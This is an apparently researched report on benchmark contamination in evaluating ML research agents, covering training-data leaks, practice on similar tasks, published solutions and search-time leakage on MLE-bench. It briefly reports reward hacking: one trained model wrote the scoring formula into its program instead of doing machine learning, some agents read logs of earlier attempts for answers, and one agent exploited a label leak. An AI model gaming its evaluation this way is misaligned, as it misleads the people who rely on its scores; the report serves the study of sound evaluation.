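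Recall probably doesn't explain most of the difference between the systems, though. The other two used some of the same models and had as much time for experiments, but recovered at most 19.2% of that paper's findings. Station's agents also failed to find that the program plans both forwards and backwards, a striking result that a model recalling the paper would probably have included.

Du and Chung also tried two open questions with no paper to match. One concerned subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait, such as a liking for cats, by training on unrelated data generated by another model that has it. The agents found that the trait transferred best when the trainable add-on to the model was intermediate in size. Other researchers reported the same pattern in a paper released after the agents' training data ended.

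This is better evidence of discovery than recovering a withheld finding, since the models couldn't have read the answer. But it comes from one run per question, and the researchers searched the agents' output by hand for findings that were new or matched recent papers. Agents that produce many findings will match a few papers by chance.

Quizzing a model about a paper can't rule out this kind of leak either. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which tests how well models propose research directions, gave five models the titles of ten recent papers and asked what the papers contained. It found no reliable recall, but cautions that this doesn't prove the models had never seen the papers. A model that can't describe a paper from its title could also have learned from later work that the paper's method succeeded.

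Comparing results by publication date has been inconclusive. *InquiTree* (2026) reports that agents did worse on papers published after their training cutoffs, whereas *FIRE-Bench* found no consistent difference.

### Models trained only on old text

A more thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before the discovery. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer Alan Turing described in 1936. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

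Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is hard. Libraries misdate some books, and old books may have modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, but their model can still give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures such leaks by asking a model about 2,344 historical events from before and after its cutoff. Correct answers about later events suggest a leak. Wrong answers about them are evidence against a leak only if the model can answer questions about earlier events. Otherwise, it may just be bad at recalling facts.

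The people who design the test can also leak knowledge. GPT-1900 is a series of models trained on text written before 1900, although the standard base model's training set includes some later data, according to the card for one version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. Another version, described in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, was given observations that 19th-century physics could not account for, such as the photoelectric effect, and trained to explain why the old theory failed.

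Physicists in 1900 didn't know which odd measurements would overturn a theory and which would turn out to be mistakes. Someone who knew the history chose the examples for GPT-1900, so the model began with much of that uncertainty removed, even if its training text was clean.

For machine learning, the main obstacle is that models with old enough training data are too weak. After seeing several examples of Python code, the model from 1930 could write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. Some projects use more recent cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists ChronoGPT, which has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. *SciTBERT* (2026) trains a new model for each year on the papers, patents and web text available by then, but its models fill in missing words and can't write programs, so they couldn't run an experiment.

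An older commercial model may be more practical. GPT-5 can write and run experiments, and its training data nominally ends four days before Muon first set a NanoGPT record. An evaluator could turn off its web access and ask it to improve the program that held the previous record. The evaluator would still need to interpret the result carefully, because training cutoffs are approximate and Muon's inventors may have discussed it online before the record.

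Testing agents in invented worlds avoids the need for old text. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, put agents in five simulated worlds, each with about five scientific laws that differ from Earth's. The agents had to find the laws by experiment. GPT-5.5 found all five in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither found more than three in ecology, physics or genetics. These figures are each model's best of three runs, and the scoring didn't penalise false laws.

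The agents couldn't get those laws from the science they remembered, though they still knew there were laws to find. In early runs, some agents looked for the answers in logs from previous attempts, so Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate the runs from one another. The worlds test experimental reasoning well, but they are a weaker test of whether an agent can find a better optimizer, because that also requires knowing the field.

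### Hindsight and rumour

It may seem unfair to disqualify an agent for vaguely remembering that an idea turned out well, because human researchers have similar knowledge. They hear at conferences that a rival group has made something work, and most of the published results they read are successes.

But a rumour can be wrong. Suppose a researcher hears which of the 20 ideas works, and such rumours are right 60% of the time. If she tests that idea first and then the others in random order until one works, she uses 40 GPU-hours on average. That is about half of what she would need without the rumour, but five times what an agent that knows the answer would need. She could also have heard the rumour while the question was still open, whereas nobody in October 2024 could have known how widely Muon would spread.

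People don't get credit for discovering a method they already know about, either. An engineer who builds Muon from memory today shows useful skill, but that doesn't make her its inventor. Wen and colleagues applied a similar standard when they discarded three of their experts' 225 predictions because the experts had already read about both ideas.

The objection is stronger for claims about routine engineering, since the agent will have the same knowledge when it does that work. But if an agent tries cropping first because it remembers that cropping worked best, its success is evidence that it can implement the idea, not that it would have picked cropping from the 20 candidates without that memory.

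## Is training on similar tasks contamination or practice?

An agent can get better at the wrist competition without reading anything about it if its developer first trains it on hundreds of other competitions. Some of what it learns will help with almost any ML project, but some may help only with Kaggle competitions, or only with the ones it practised on. Researchers disagree about how much of this learning counts as contamination.

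### How an agent practises

A training environment is an executable task with automatic scoring. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the task, the environment runs the model's code, and the score becomes a reward. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely, without needing to show the model a correct solution.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, use a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the program compares their rewards:

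Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward for one attempt, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

SandMLE gives up to 0.1 for correct formatting and 0.3 for a valid submission. It then adds 0.1 for passing the median threshold, 0.2 for bronze, 0.2 for silver and 0.1 for gold. Suppose an agent practises on a hand X-ray competition and makes four attempts.

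| Attempt | Reward | A |
|---|---|---|
| The code crashes | 0.1 | −1.50 |
| Valid, but below the median | 0.4 | −0.12 |
| Above the median | 0.5 | +0.35 |
| Bronze medal | 0.7 | +1.27 |

If the bronze attempt was the only one that cropped the images, the agent becomes more likely to crop next time, even though nobody told it to. An agent that practised on the wrist competition itself could likewise learn to distrust the careless hospital's labels. Removing the winners' write-up from its training data wouldn't undo this, because the agent would have learned it from practice rather than from a document.

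### Practising on the test itself

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained agents directly on 12 MLE-bench competitions. They used a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for each competition and trained it on batches of 128 complete programs. A program that didn't produce a valid submission got a reward of −10, plus 0.1 for each stage it had completed, such as loading the data. For a valid submission, the reward was the score from MLE-bench's grader.

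Training took one to three days per competition. The best of 128 programs from the trained model beat much larger models, which had not trained on the tasks, in eight of the 12 competitions. The average improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 22%. In a competition to identify plants from their leaves, the trained model's error was 0.124 and Claude's was 0.436.

The overlap here is complete, because each model practised on the same task that later tested it, with rewards that came from the test labels. Each model also received a test score for every valid program it wrote, which MLE-bench normally withholds. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether it is better to use compute to train a small model or to run a large one, and practising on a single task makes sense for that question. But the scores don't measure how a model would do in a competition it hadn't practised on, which they leave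 to future work.

Rewards can also teach habits that are useless elsewhere. When the reward depended only on the test score, the model stopped doing machine learning in a competition to pick out the words that convey a tweet's sentiment. Instead, it wrote the scoring formula into its program and used it to search the test tweets for phrases.

### Practising on other competitions

*MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) separates practice from testing. It includes more than 200 Kaggle competitions, with 150 for training and 50 for evaluation. The original candidates came from the benchmarks MLE-bench (68) and DSBench (74) and directly from Kaggle (75), and the team removed duplicates across these sources. In each environment, an agent can run code, read the error messages and the score, and try again.

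The evaluation set has only 50 tasks, so at least 18 of the 68 MLE-bench competitions in MLE-Dojo are outside it, and most of those are probably in the training set. A developer who trained an agent on MLE-Dojo and reported its score on all of MLE-bench would be testing it partly on competitions it had practised on. Using MLE-Dojo's own evaluation set avoids this. Removing duplicates may still leave later editions of a test competition, and MLE-InsightBench excluded those editions. Qiang and colleagues compare eight existing models on the 50 tasks, which shows how hard the tasks are but not how much an agent gains from training on the other 150.

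SandMLE goes further and invents its practice tasks. Zhou and colleagues started from 60 competitions in MLE-bench's medium, hard and development sets, and kept the 22 in its easy set, MLE-bench Lite, for testing. A language model reduces each of the 60 competitions to its basic structure, such as the type of data and the number of categories. It then moves the problem to a different field, adds noise, and makes up a hidden rule that connects the data to the labels. Another model writes a program that generates the data.

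In one original competition, entrants identified animal species in photographs. SandMLE turned it into a task about classifying road damage in 147 artificial pictures with motion blur. An agent can't learn the animal labels or the quirks of the original photographs from this task, because none of the original data remains. The tiny datasets also cut the average running time of a program from 196 seconds to 14, which makes it practical to train on thousands of attempts. After checks, the 60 competitions yielded 848 practice tasks, plus 64 for validation.

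The table shows how many of the 22 MLE-bench Lite competitions each model won a medal in. For comparison, the team also trained each model to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5's work on the 60 original competitions.

| Model | Untrained | After practice on invented tasks | After imitating Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 | 6 | 5 |

These gains from practice range from 25% to 101% in relative terms, but they amount to between one and three extra competitions. All three models improved, which is encouraging, though a few lucky runs could account for a difference this small. With the AIDE scaffold instead of the one used in training, the 14B model won one more medal than before practice and the 30B model won no more.

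Zhou and colleagues also tested the two larger models on 62 further competitions from MLE-Dojo, where the score is roughly the percentage of human entries that the agent beat. With MLE-Dojo's own scaffold, the 30B model rose from 29.1 to 38.6 and the 14B model from 9.6 to 12.6. With AIDE, the 30B model gained 2.7 points and the 14B model 0.1. MLE-Dojo also draws on MLE-bench, so some of the 62 competitions may have been among the original 60. The result is clearest if none were, but the agent would have practised only on an invented variant of any that were.

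Much of this improvement came from submitting valid files more often. The 30B model's rate of valid submissions rose from 71% to 84% with MLE-Dojo's scaffold and from 60% to 77% with AIDE. If failed submissions score zero, the average score among valid ones fell in three of the four comparisons, although the newly completed tasks may have been harder. The training reward gave more for a valid submission than for anything else. Submitting valid files reliably is useful in any ML project, but it is different from building better models.

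Training the 30B model to imitate Claude's work on real competitions lowered its score on the same 62 competitions from 29.1 to 7.3 when it used MLE-Dojo's scaffold. Apparently, the model had learned habits that suited only the scaffold in Claude's examples. So practice on real competitions transferred worse than practice on invented ones, at least when it meant copying another model's work.

### Practice tasks made from papers

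Developers can also turn papers into practice tasks. In *RSI-Forge* (2026), one agent adapts a paper's research problem into an executable task with development data and a held-out test set, and a second agent reviews the task. A third reproduces the paper's method within the compute limit that solvers will face, and its result becomes the baseline. In *Scientist World* (2026), a series of agents reproduces a paper's main result without human help and leaves a working set-up that later agents can use to try to improve on that result.

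A held-out test set shows whether a solution works on new data for the same research problem, but not whether an agent that practised on one paper would do better on another. A developer who planned to test on PaperBench would also have to leave its 20 papers out of the practice tasks. Withholding only the papers' text would not be enough, because an agent can learn a method from rewards alone, as in the X-ray example.

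### Two definitions of contamination

Li and Flanigan (2024) would object to much of this practice. Their paper *Task Contamination* defines the term as having training examples of a task in a model's pretraining data. They are concerned with claims that a model can do a task "zero-shot", meaning without having seen any examples of it. If the model has seen some, the claim is false even if every test question is new.

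"Task Contamination: Language Models May Not Be Few-Shot Anymore" tested 12 models, mostly from the GPT-3 era, on 16 classification datasets and checked whether each model did better than always giving the most common answer. Models did so significantly more often on datasets released before their training data was collected. Newer datasets were not harder for models fine-tuned on them, so rising difficulty probably doesn't explain the pattern.

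However, a dataset's training examples and test questions usually come out together, so release dates can't show whether a model practiced on the training examples or saw the test answers. Direct evidence from the training data was mixed. The fine-tuning data for Vicuna, an early chatbot, had 33 examples of one reasoning test, and Vicuna scored 10.6% higher on that test than the model it was built from. But another chatbot, Alpaca, gained 24.2% on a test for which the researchers found no examples.

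*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines contamination as leaked information that gives a signal about the correct answer to at least one test question. Training on other examples of the same task doesn't count. The paper calls what a model learns this way "prior task understanding" and notes that some tests, such as answering questions from memory, depend on it.

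Their experiments compared practice with leaked test data. They gave GPT-2 Large extra pretraining on either the test set or an equally large set of similar, unleaked examples, and then fine-tuned it on a third set. On summarization tasks, the similar examples mostly helped about as much as the test set itself. Fine-tuning directly on the test set helped more than either kind of pretraining. GPT-2 is a very old model, but the result shows that training data can be clean by this definition and still raise a score as much as a leak.

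The two definitions conflict less than they seem to. An agent trained on MLE-Dojo's 150 competitions and tested on the other 50 is clean according to Palavalli and colleagues and contaminated according to Li and Flanigan. Palavalli and colleagues do accept that practice can invalidate a zero-shot claim, but few people would make that claim about a Kaggle agent. An employer wants an agent that has done this kind of work before. But if a company says its agent learned ML engineering from general reading alone, 150 practice competitions would make the claim false.

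### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) take a third position in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding exam-style questions to the training data or choosing the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. They regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but worry that it distorts comparisons, because a model that has practised more can look better than a more capable one.

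They tested 56 models on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, the school maths test. To compare newer and older models that had used the same amount of training compute, they fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Accuracy on the test |
| C | Compute used in pretraining |
| c | The level of log C at which models start to do better than guessing |
| α | How quickly accuracy then rises |
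| N | 1 for models trained after November 2023, 0 for earlier ones |
| θ | The newer models' advantage at equal compute |
| r | Accuracy from guessing |

The newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The team then gave all 56 models the same practice before testing them again: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to 0.5 points. The older models gained much more from the practice, which suggests that the newer ones had already had similar training.

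To check this explanation, the researchers gave practice to one copy of each older model but not to another. This produced gaps much like the original ones, which disappeared when all the copies were given further practice. The researchers also tried two formats of a test of school science questions. Newer and older models did equally well when their answer was taken to be the one they assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the test listed the options and asked the models to choose, the newer ones led by 12 points. If the newer models had simply memorized the questions, they should have led in both formats.

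The researchers compare this with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

In principle, an evaluator could treat ML agents this way by giving them all the same 150 competitions to practise on. Suppose agent A, which has already practised on Kaggle tasks, has a 0.40 chance of a medal in the wrist competition, and agent B, which hasn't, has a 0.30 chance. After both practise on the 150 competitions, A's chance rises to 0.41 and B's to 0.45. An employer who needs an agent today should choose A, but a developer looking for a model to train further should choose B.

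Giving both agents equal practice would be expensive, since each attempt means running ML experiments, and outsiders usually can't train a company's closed models this way. It also wouldn't remove every unfair advantage. Both agents could learn from practice to crop X-rays, but if only A had read the winners' write-up, only A would know about the careless hospital.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). Average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings of the models rose from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%.

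This is good evidence that unequal preparation explains much of the disagreement between ordinary benchmarks. But the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the tests were mostly short questions. The adjusted score measures what a model could do after further training, so Zhang and colleagues recommend ordinary testing for anyone who wants to use a model as it is.

### Skill bought with practice

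François Chollet raised a more basic objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). With unlimited practice, a developer can train a system to almost any level of skill at a given task, so that skill is weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into skill at new tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start and how far the tasks differ from its experience. On this view, two agents that win medals in 40% of new competitions are not equally intelligent if one practised on 15 competitions and the other on 15,000.

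Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, make a similar point about GSM8K. A model that has seen only three such maths problems may need to reason through the fourth. After 10,000, it may be able to solve the next by completing a familiar pattern, which they compare to muscle memory, and a correct answer would look the same as one reached by reasoning.

Giving every model the same final practice doesn't answer Chollet's objection, because it doesn't account for what the models learned earlier. An evaluator would have to count all the relevant experience, and companies rarely publish enough about their training data to make that possible.

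The objection matters little for routine engineering, because an employer cares about the result. It matters more when a company claims that its agent will advance the frontier of AI research, where there may be no large collection of similar solved problems to practise on. The agent's ability to learn quickly from a few experiments would then matter more than the number of competitions it has seen.

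### Practice that nobody planned

A model may have practised for a test without its developer intending it to. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates, texts with the same or nearly the same content as a test question but different wording. They call training on such texts soft contamination.

They studied Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public. They used another model to convert the test questions, all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data into lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers. An AI judge then examined the training texts that most closely matched each question.

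The judge found at least one semantic duplicate for 77.5% of 468 problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests, and for all 257 problems in MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises. The CodeForces figure was 28.4% when the judge checked only the closest match for each problem instead of the closest 100. A fuller search might find more duplicates, although the results also depend on how strictly the judge defined a duplicate. The team also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of about half the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, which Olmo 3's developers used to evaluate the model.

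To measure the effect, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of half of a benchmark's questions. Most came with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on that half of the questions, on the other half and on a related benchmark. MuSR, in the table below, consists of short murder mysteries, and its related benchmark is another set of detective stories. The related benchmark for ZebraLogic is the set of school science questions, and the one for MBPP is HumanEval.

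| Practice material | Score before | Practised half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, most heavily rewritten | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
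| MBPP, rewritten | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

On MuSR the model gained more than 20 points on both halves, so it must have learned something about these mysteries in general rather than the answers to particular ones. But it hardly improved on the other detective stories, which the researchers call shallow generalization. Training on texts that were merely similar to the questions barely helped on MuSR or MBPP, so not every text on the same subject counts as practice.

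The results for the other benchmarks are less uniform. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems helped mainly on the half used for training, as we would expect from memorization. Training on rewritten versions helped on both halves and raised the score on a different benchmark, HumanEval, by nearly 12 points, perhaps because the rewritten versions were varied and well written.

The choice of related benchmarks may also have hidden some transfer. Logic puzzles have little in common with school science, so the lack of improvement there is unsurprising. The other detective stories are very hard, so a modest gain in skill may not have been enough to solve many more of them.

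In these experiments the model trained on little except test material. To test a more realistic amount, the team used its MBPP search to estimate how common duplicates are in training data. About 40% of the matches sampled from the closest 0.1% were duplicates, which implies 4 duplicates of each question per 10,000 training texts (0.4 × 0.001). The team therefore replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR mysteries.

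The resulting model scored 66.4 on the practised mysteries, compared with 50.0 for a model trained only on ordinary examples. (The paper's text gives the difference as 12 points, but its scores give 16.4.) On the other half it scored 54.4, a gain of only 4.4 points, and that gain disappeared when the team repeated the experiment with a different model. So even a small number of retellings can inflate scores on the same questions, but there is only weak evidence that a realistic number also improves scores on the rest of the benchmark.

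The dose of close duplicates may be realistic for simple programming exercises, because many people write similar ones independently. Few people would independently write a close duplicate of a whole Kaggle competition or research paper. Close duplicates of ML research tasks are more likely to come from later competitions on the same data and from environments that developers build to resemble a benchmark.

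Spiesberger and colleagues mention an objection to their project, that AI developers may not need models to generalise if they can include every common task in the training data. They accept that covering every common task is a legitimate aim, but doubt that the resulting model would be equivalent to one that can handle unfamiliar tasks.

### How far does the gain reach?

These experiments suggest a graded test for practice. An evaluator can test an agent before and after it practises, with the same scaffold and time limit, on tasks that are less and less like the practice tasks. Unlike ConStat, this test compares the agent with an earlier version of itself.

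| Furthest point at which the agent improves | Example after practice on the wrist competition | What the agent probably learned |
|---|---|---|
| The same task | New wrist X-rays from the same hospitals | Quirks of this competition |
| The rest of the benchmark | Other MLE-bench competitions | Habits that suit this benchmark |
| A sibling benchmark | Competitions from another collection | Skill at this kind of engineering |
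| Different research work | Replicating a paper or inventing a training method | More general research skill |

Suppose practice raises an agent's chance of success by 0.30 on the wrist competition, 0.15 on other MLE-bench competitions, 0.12 on a sibling benchmark and 0.03 on replication tasks. Half of the gain is then specific to the wrist competition, and only a tenth carries over to replication. An evaluator making a claim about Kaggle-style engineering could treat the 0.12 as real improvement. But the practice would barely improve research ability in general, so a higher MLE-bench score would be a misleading sign of progress there.

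Existing studies of ML agents have covered only part of this range.

| Practice | Same tasks | Rest of the benchmark | Sibling benchmark | Different research work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' 12 competitions | Better than large models on 8 of 12 | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| SandMLE's invented tasks | Rewards rose during training | 1 to 3 more medals in 22 competitions | 0.1 to 9.4 points higher on 62 competitions | Not measured |

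Even SandMLE's related benchmark is closely similar, since both collections come from Kaggle and use the same format. A replication task would differ more. Testing on *PaperBenchX* (2026), which covers reproduction in 12 research areas, or on Ye and colleagues' astrophysics tasks would show whether any improvement extends beyond machine learning.

The closest evidence on whether practice transfers more widely comes from training on a broader mix of work. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated 1,535 tasks based on professional work in 25 fields and removed overlap with their test benchmarks. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 2,852 records of a stronger model attempting the tasks. The trained model's scores rose on all 12 benchmarks they tried, which covered coding, workplace tasks and general reasoning.

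They also gave the model 12 hours for each of several AI research tasks, and it kept experimenting and improving on its first solutions. These case studies show that the trained model can do such work, but they are weaker evidence than the benchmarks of how much of that ability came from the practice.

The graded test depends on a good choice of tasks. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks on which agents can learn from experience, describes two ways to choose badly. If the practice tasks demonstrate the exact procedure that the test requires, an agent can improve by reusing a template. If the practice tasks have nothing in common with the test, a lack of improvement doesn't show that the agent is bad at learning. *GDPevo* therefore spreads individual rules across the practice tasks and combines them in new ways in the test. In a version for medical images, one practice task might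 reward cropping, another might reward keeping each patient's images together when splitting the data, and the test competition would require both.

Practice, like the advice in MLE-InsightBench, could also help an agent use solutions it has already read. The models in the SandMLE experiments may have seen write-ups of the 22 test competitions, so the cleanest comparison would use competitions that opened after the models' pretraining cutoff.

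## What changes once solutions to a benchmark are public?

Releasing a benchmark prompts people to post solutions to it, logs of their agents' attempts, bug reports and advice about which models do well. It can also lead to new training material. SandMLE's practice tasks, for example, exist only because MLE-bench does. Exposure to material that exists only because of the benchmark is second-order contamination. First-order material would exist anyway, such as the wrist competition's winning write-up, which went online years before any benchmark adopted the task.

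### What a release leaves behind

| Second-order material | Example for the wrist competition | Use on a new elbow competition |
|---|---|---|
| Solution repositories | Complete programs by agents that won medals | Some, as templates |
| Agent logs | Forty failed programs and the one that won bronze | Some, if the failures are common ones |
| Preparation scripts | The rule that picks 2,000 test images from the 20,000 public ones | None |
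| Error analyses | A report that the file names reveal which wrists are broken | None |
| Lists of successful models | Advice to use a particular image network for this task | Some |
| Generated training data | Practice competitions modelled on this one | Depends on how closely they copy it |

MLE-bench has real examples of most of these. In February 2026, the GitHub user hundredwz submitted scores for an agent called LoongFlow and linked to the code the agent had written for every competition in which it won a medal (*Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, 2026).

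Bug reports can be even more useful to a later agent. On the benchmark's GitHub page, Chan and colleagues list four competitions whose files reveal the answers. One asks which online requests for free pizza succeeded, and a field in the data gives the outcome. Another is about recognising gestures, and its test files contain the labels. The team that reported the gesture leak also posted its agent's full log, which shows how the agent found and used the leak. Since the benchmark has 75 competitions, exploiting all four leaks could raise an agent's medal rate by up to 5.3 percentage points.

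OpenAI postponed the repairs because changing the tasks would have invalidated scores already on the leaderboard. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes its own fixes for three of the leaks and for a fourth competition with missing data. Its scores therefore come from a slightly different benchmark.

Second-order material can reach a later agent in several ways. A developer who collects web text for pretraining will pick up repositories and bug reports unless a filter removes them. A developer may also fine-tune a model on logs of successful runs, much as Zhou and colleagues trained models to imitate Claude's work on 60 MLE-bench competitions. An agent with web access can find the same pages during its run. Finally, the person who builds a scaffold can read the leaderboard, notice which image networks keep winning and write that into the agent's instructions, so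 the model gets the information without training on it or searching for it.

Using published solutions to a benchmark is harder to defend as ordinary learning than reading Kaggle write-ups. Engineers read those write-ups to prepare for their next project, but a list of the best networks for MLE-bench's 75 tasks is useful mainly for scoring well on MLE-bench. The original contestants had no such list, and an engineer starting a new project for an employer won't have one either.

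Published solutions can also reveal information about the benchmark's test labels, even if nobody posts the labels themselves. Kaggle ranked the wrist competition's winners on its own private images, whereas the benchmark awards medals based on its 2,000 test images. If 50 teams post only the programs that won medals on the benchmark, they have used the labels of those 2,000 images to decide what to publish. A model trained on those programs therefore gets a little information about the labels.

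Second-order material can also reintroduce solutions that a developer has removed from a model's training data. Suppose the developer deletes the winning write-up and all its retellings. An earlier agent that knew the write-up may have posted a program that crops each image to the joint and gives less weight to hospital 7. The model can then learn both tricks from the program, which may not mention Kaggle.

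Still, a document's origin doesn't settle whether it is a contaminant. A reader might learn from a log that agents often run out of time because they start with too large a network, and that lesson helps as much on an elbow task as on a wrist task. Conversely, the labels for MLE-bench's toxic-comment competition are a contaminant even though they were public before the benchmark existed. An evaluator has to ask how much a document helps on sibling tasks, though second-order material is less likely to help on them.

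### The rise in medal rates

Chan and colleagues published the MLE-bench leaderboard, which OpenAI hosts on GitHub. Teams run their own agents and submit the results. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* reports that the leaderboard's best medal rate rose from 17% in late 2024 to over 60% in early 2026.

| Date | Agent | Language model | Hours | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
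| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 24 | 22.4% |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 35.1% |
| October 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 43.6% |
| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 59.6% |
| January 2026 | PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 52.0% |
| January 2026 | PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 61.3% |
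| February 2026 | Disarray | Four models | 24 | 77.8%, with known leakage |

Better language models explain part of the rise. R&D-Agent gained about 13 points when it moved from o1-preview to GPT-5, despite having half the time. Running time also matters, since 12 extra hours added about 9 points to PiEvolve's score.

Famou-Agent's medal rate rose 16 points in under three months with the same language model and time limit, so the gain must have come mostly from the program around the model. The cause could have been a better search procedure, stored advice about the tasks, or feedback from the test set, and we can't determine which from the medal rate alone.

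Differences in hardware also make the comparison harder. OpenAI recommends one A10, a modest GPU, but doesn't require it. A GitHub user who surveyed the submissions in spring 2026 found that they used anything from one V100, an older GPU, to two much faster H100s, and ran for 12 to 36 hours. *Praxist* (2026) compares agents only with one another on the same pool of machines, and leaves out the public leaderboard because its entries follow different conventions.

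### Searching for winning solutions

The same GitHub user complained that some entries had outside help with the tasks. The user alleged that MLE-STAR, KAPSO and MARS+ searched the web during their runs for leading models and competition-winning solutions, and that MLEvolve and ML-Master 2.0 came with stored model recommendations for the benchmark's tasks.

*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* supports part of this complaint. It says that MLE-STAR and MARS search the web, and that neither reports limiting the search to material about other tasks. It also says that ML-Master 2.0 excluded the target competitions from its stored lessons by name. This is a partial defence, because lessons from later editions of the same competitions could remain.

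*MARS* (2026), published before the complaint, lists an expert knowledge base for Famou-Agent but none for MARS+. This doesn't refute the charge about MARS+, because an agent can search the web without keeping a knowledge base. But the complaint doesn't show that any agent opened a solution to the competition it was working on, which is what MLE-bench's rules forbid.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much such searches raised MLE-bench scores. The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from quiz questions. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) described the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination* after finding that search agents came across test questions on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. They detected contamination by matching web addresses, which can miss answers on forums and flag pages that contain no answers.

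In June 2026, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* measured its three levels of leakage on six sets of medical questions. The researchers used Tongyi Deep Research as the main agent because they could inspect every search it made. The figures in the third column are for MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions.

| What the search finds | How the researchers detect it | Correct before and after the find | Equivalent for the wrist competition |
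|---|---|---|---|
| A page about the benchmark | The address matches a list of data-hosting, exam and benchmark sites | 28% → 17% | The benchmark's GitHub page |
| The question or its context | A long run of text matches the question | 14% → 26% | The competition's original page |
| The answer | An AI judge reads the page | 19% → 79% | A repository with medal-winning code |

The judge was fairly accurate. On one set of questions, it found 83.3% of the leaked answers that human reviewers had identified and raised no false alarms. On another, 94.85% of its detections were correct. The fall in the first row is partly an artefact of the scoring, because the researchers counted a step as wrong if the agent hadn't yet given an answer.

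The agent found explicit answers to about a quarter of MedMCQA questions (507 of 2,089), but rarely found any on newer and harder tests. The study estimated that finding the answer made the agent 2.2 to 8.9 times as likely, depending on the test, to get the question right at any given later step. Finding pages about the benchmark usually did not have this effect.

The main result is that leakage can inflate scores by up to 4 percentage points, a figure based on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on those for which it found no page about the benchmark. But it found an explicit answer to only three questions, which could have raised its score by at most 2 points. The rest of the difference must come from weaker hints or from one group of questions being easier. On two of the other tests, the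 agent did worse on the questions for which it had found pages about the benchmark.

Frequent leakage doesn't always inflate scores much. Gemini Deep Research opened a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical licensing questions, but it scored 97% even without web search, which left little room to improve, and 99% with it. A leaked solution would matter more for an MLE-bench agent whose programs usually fall just short of a medal.

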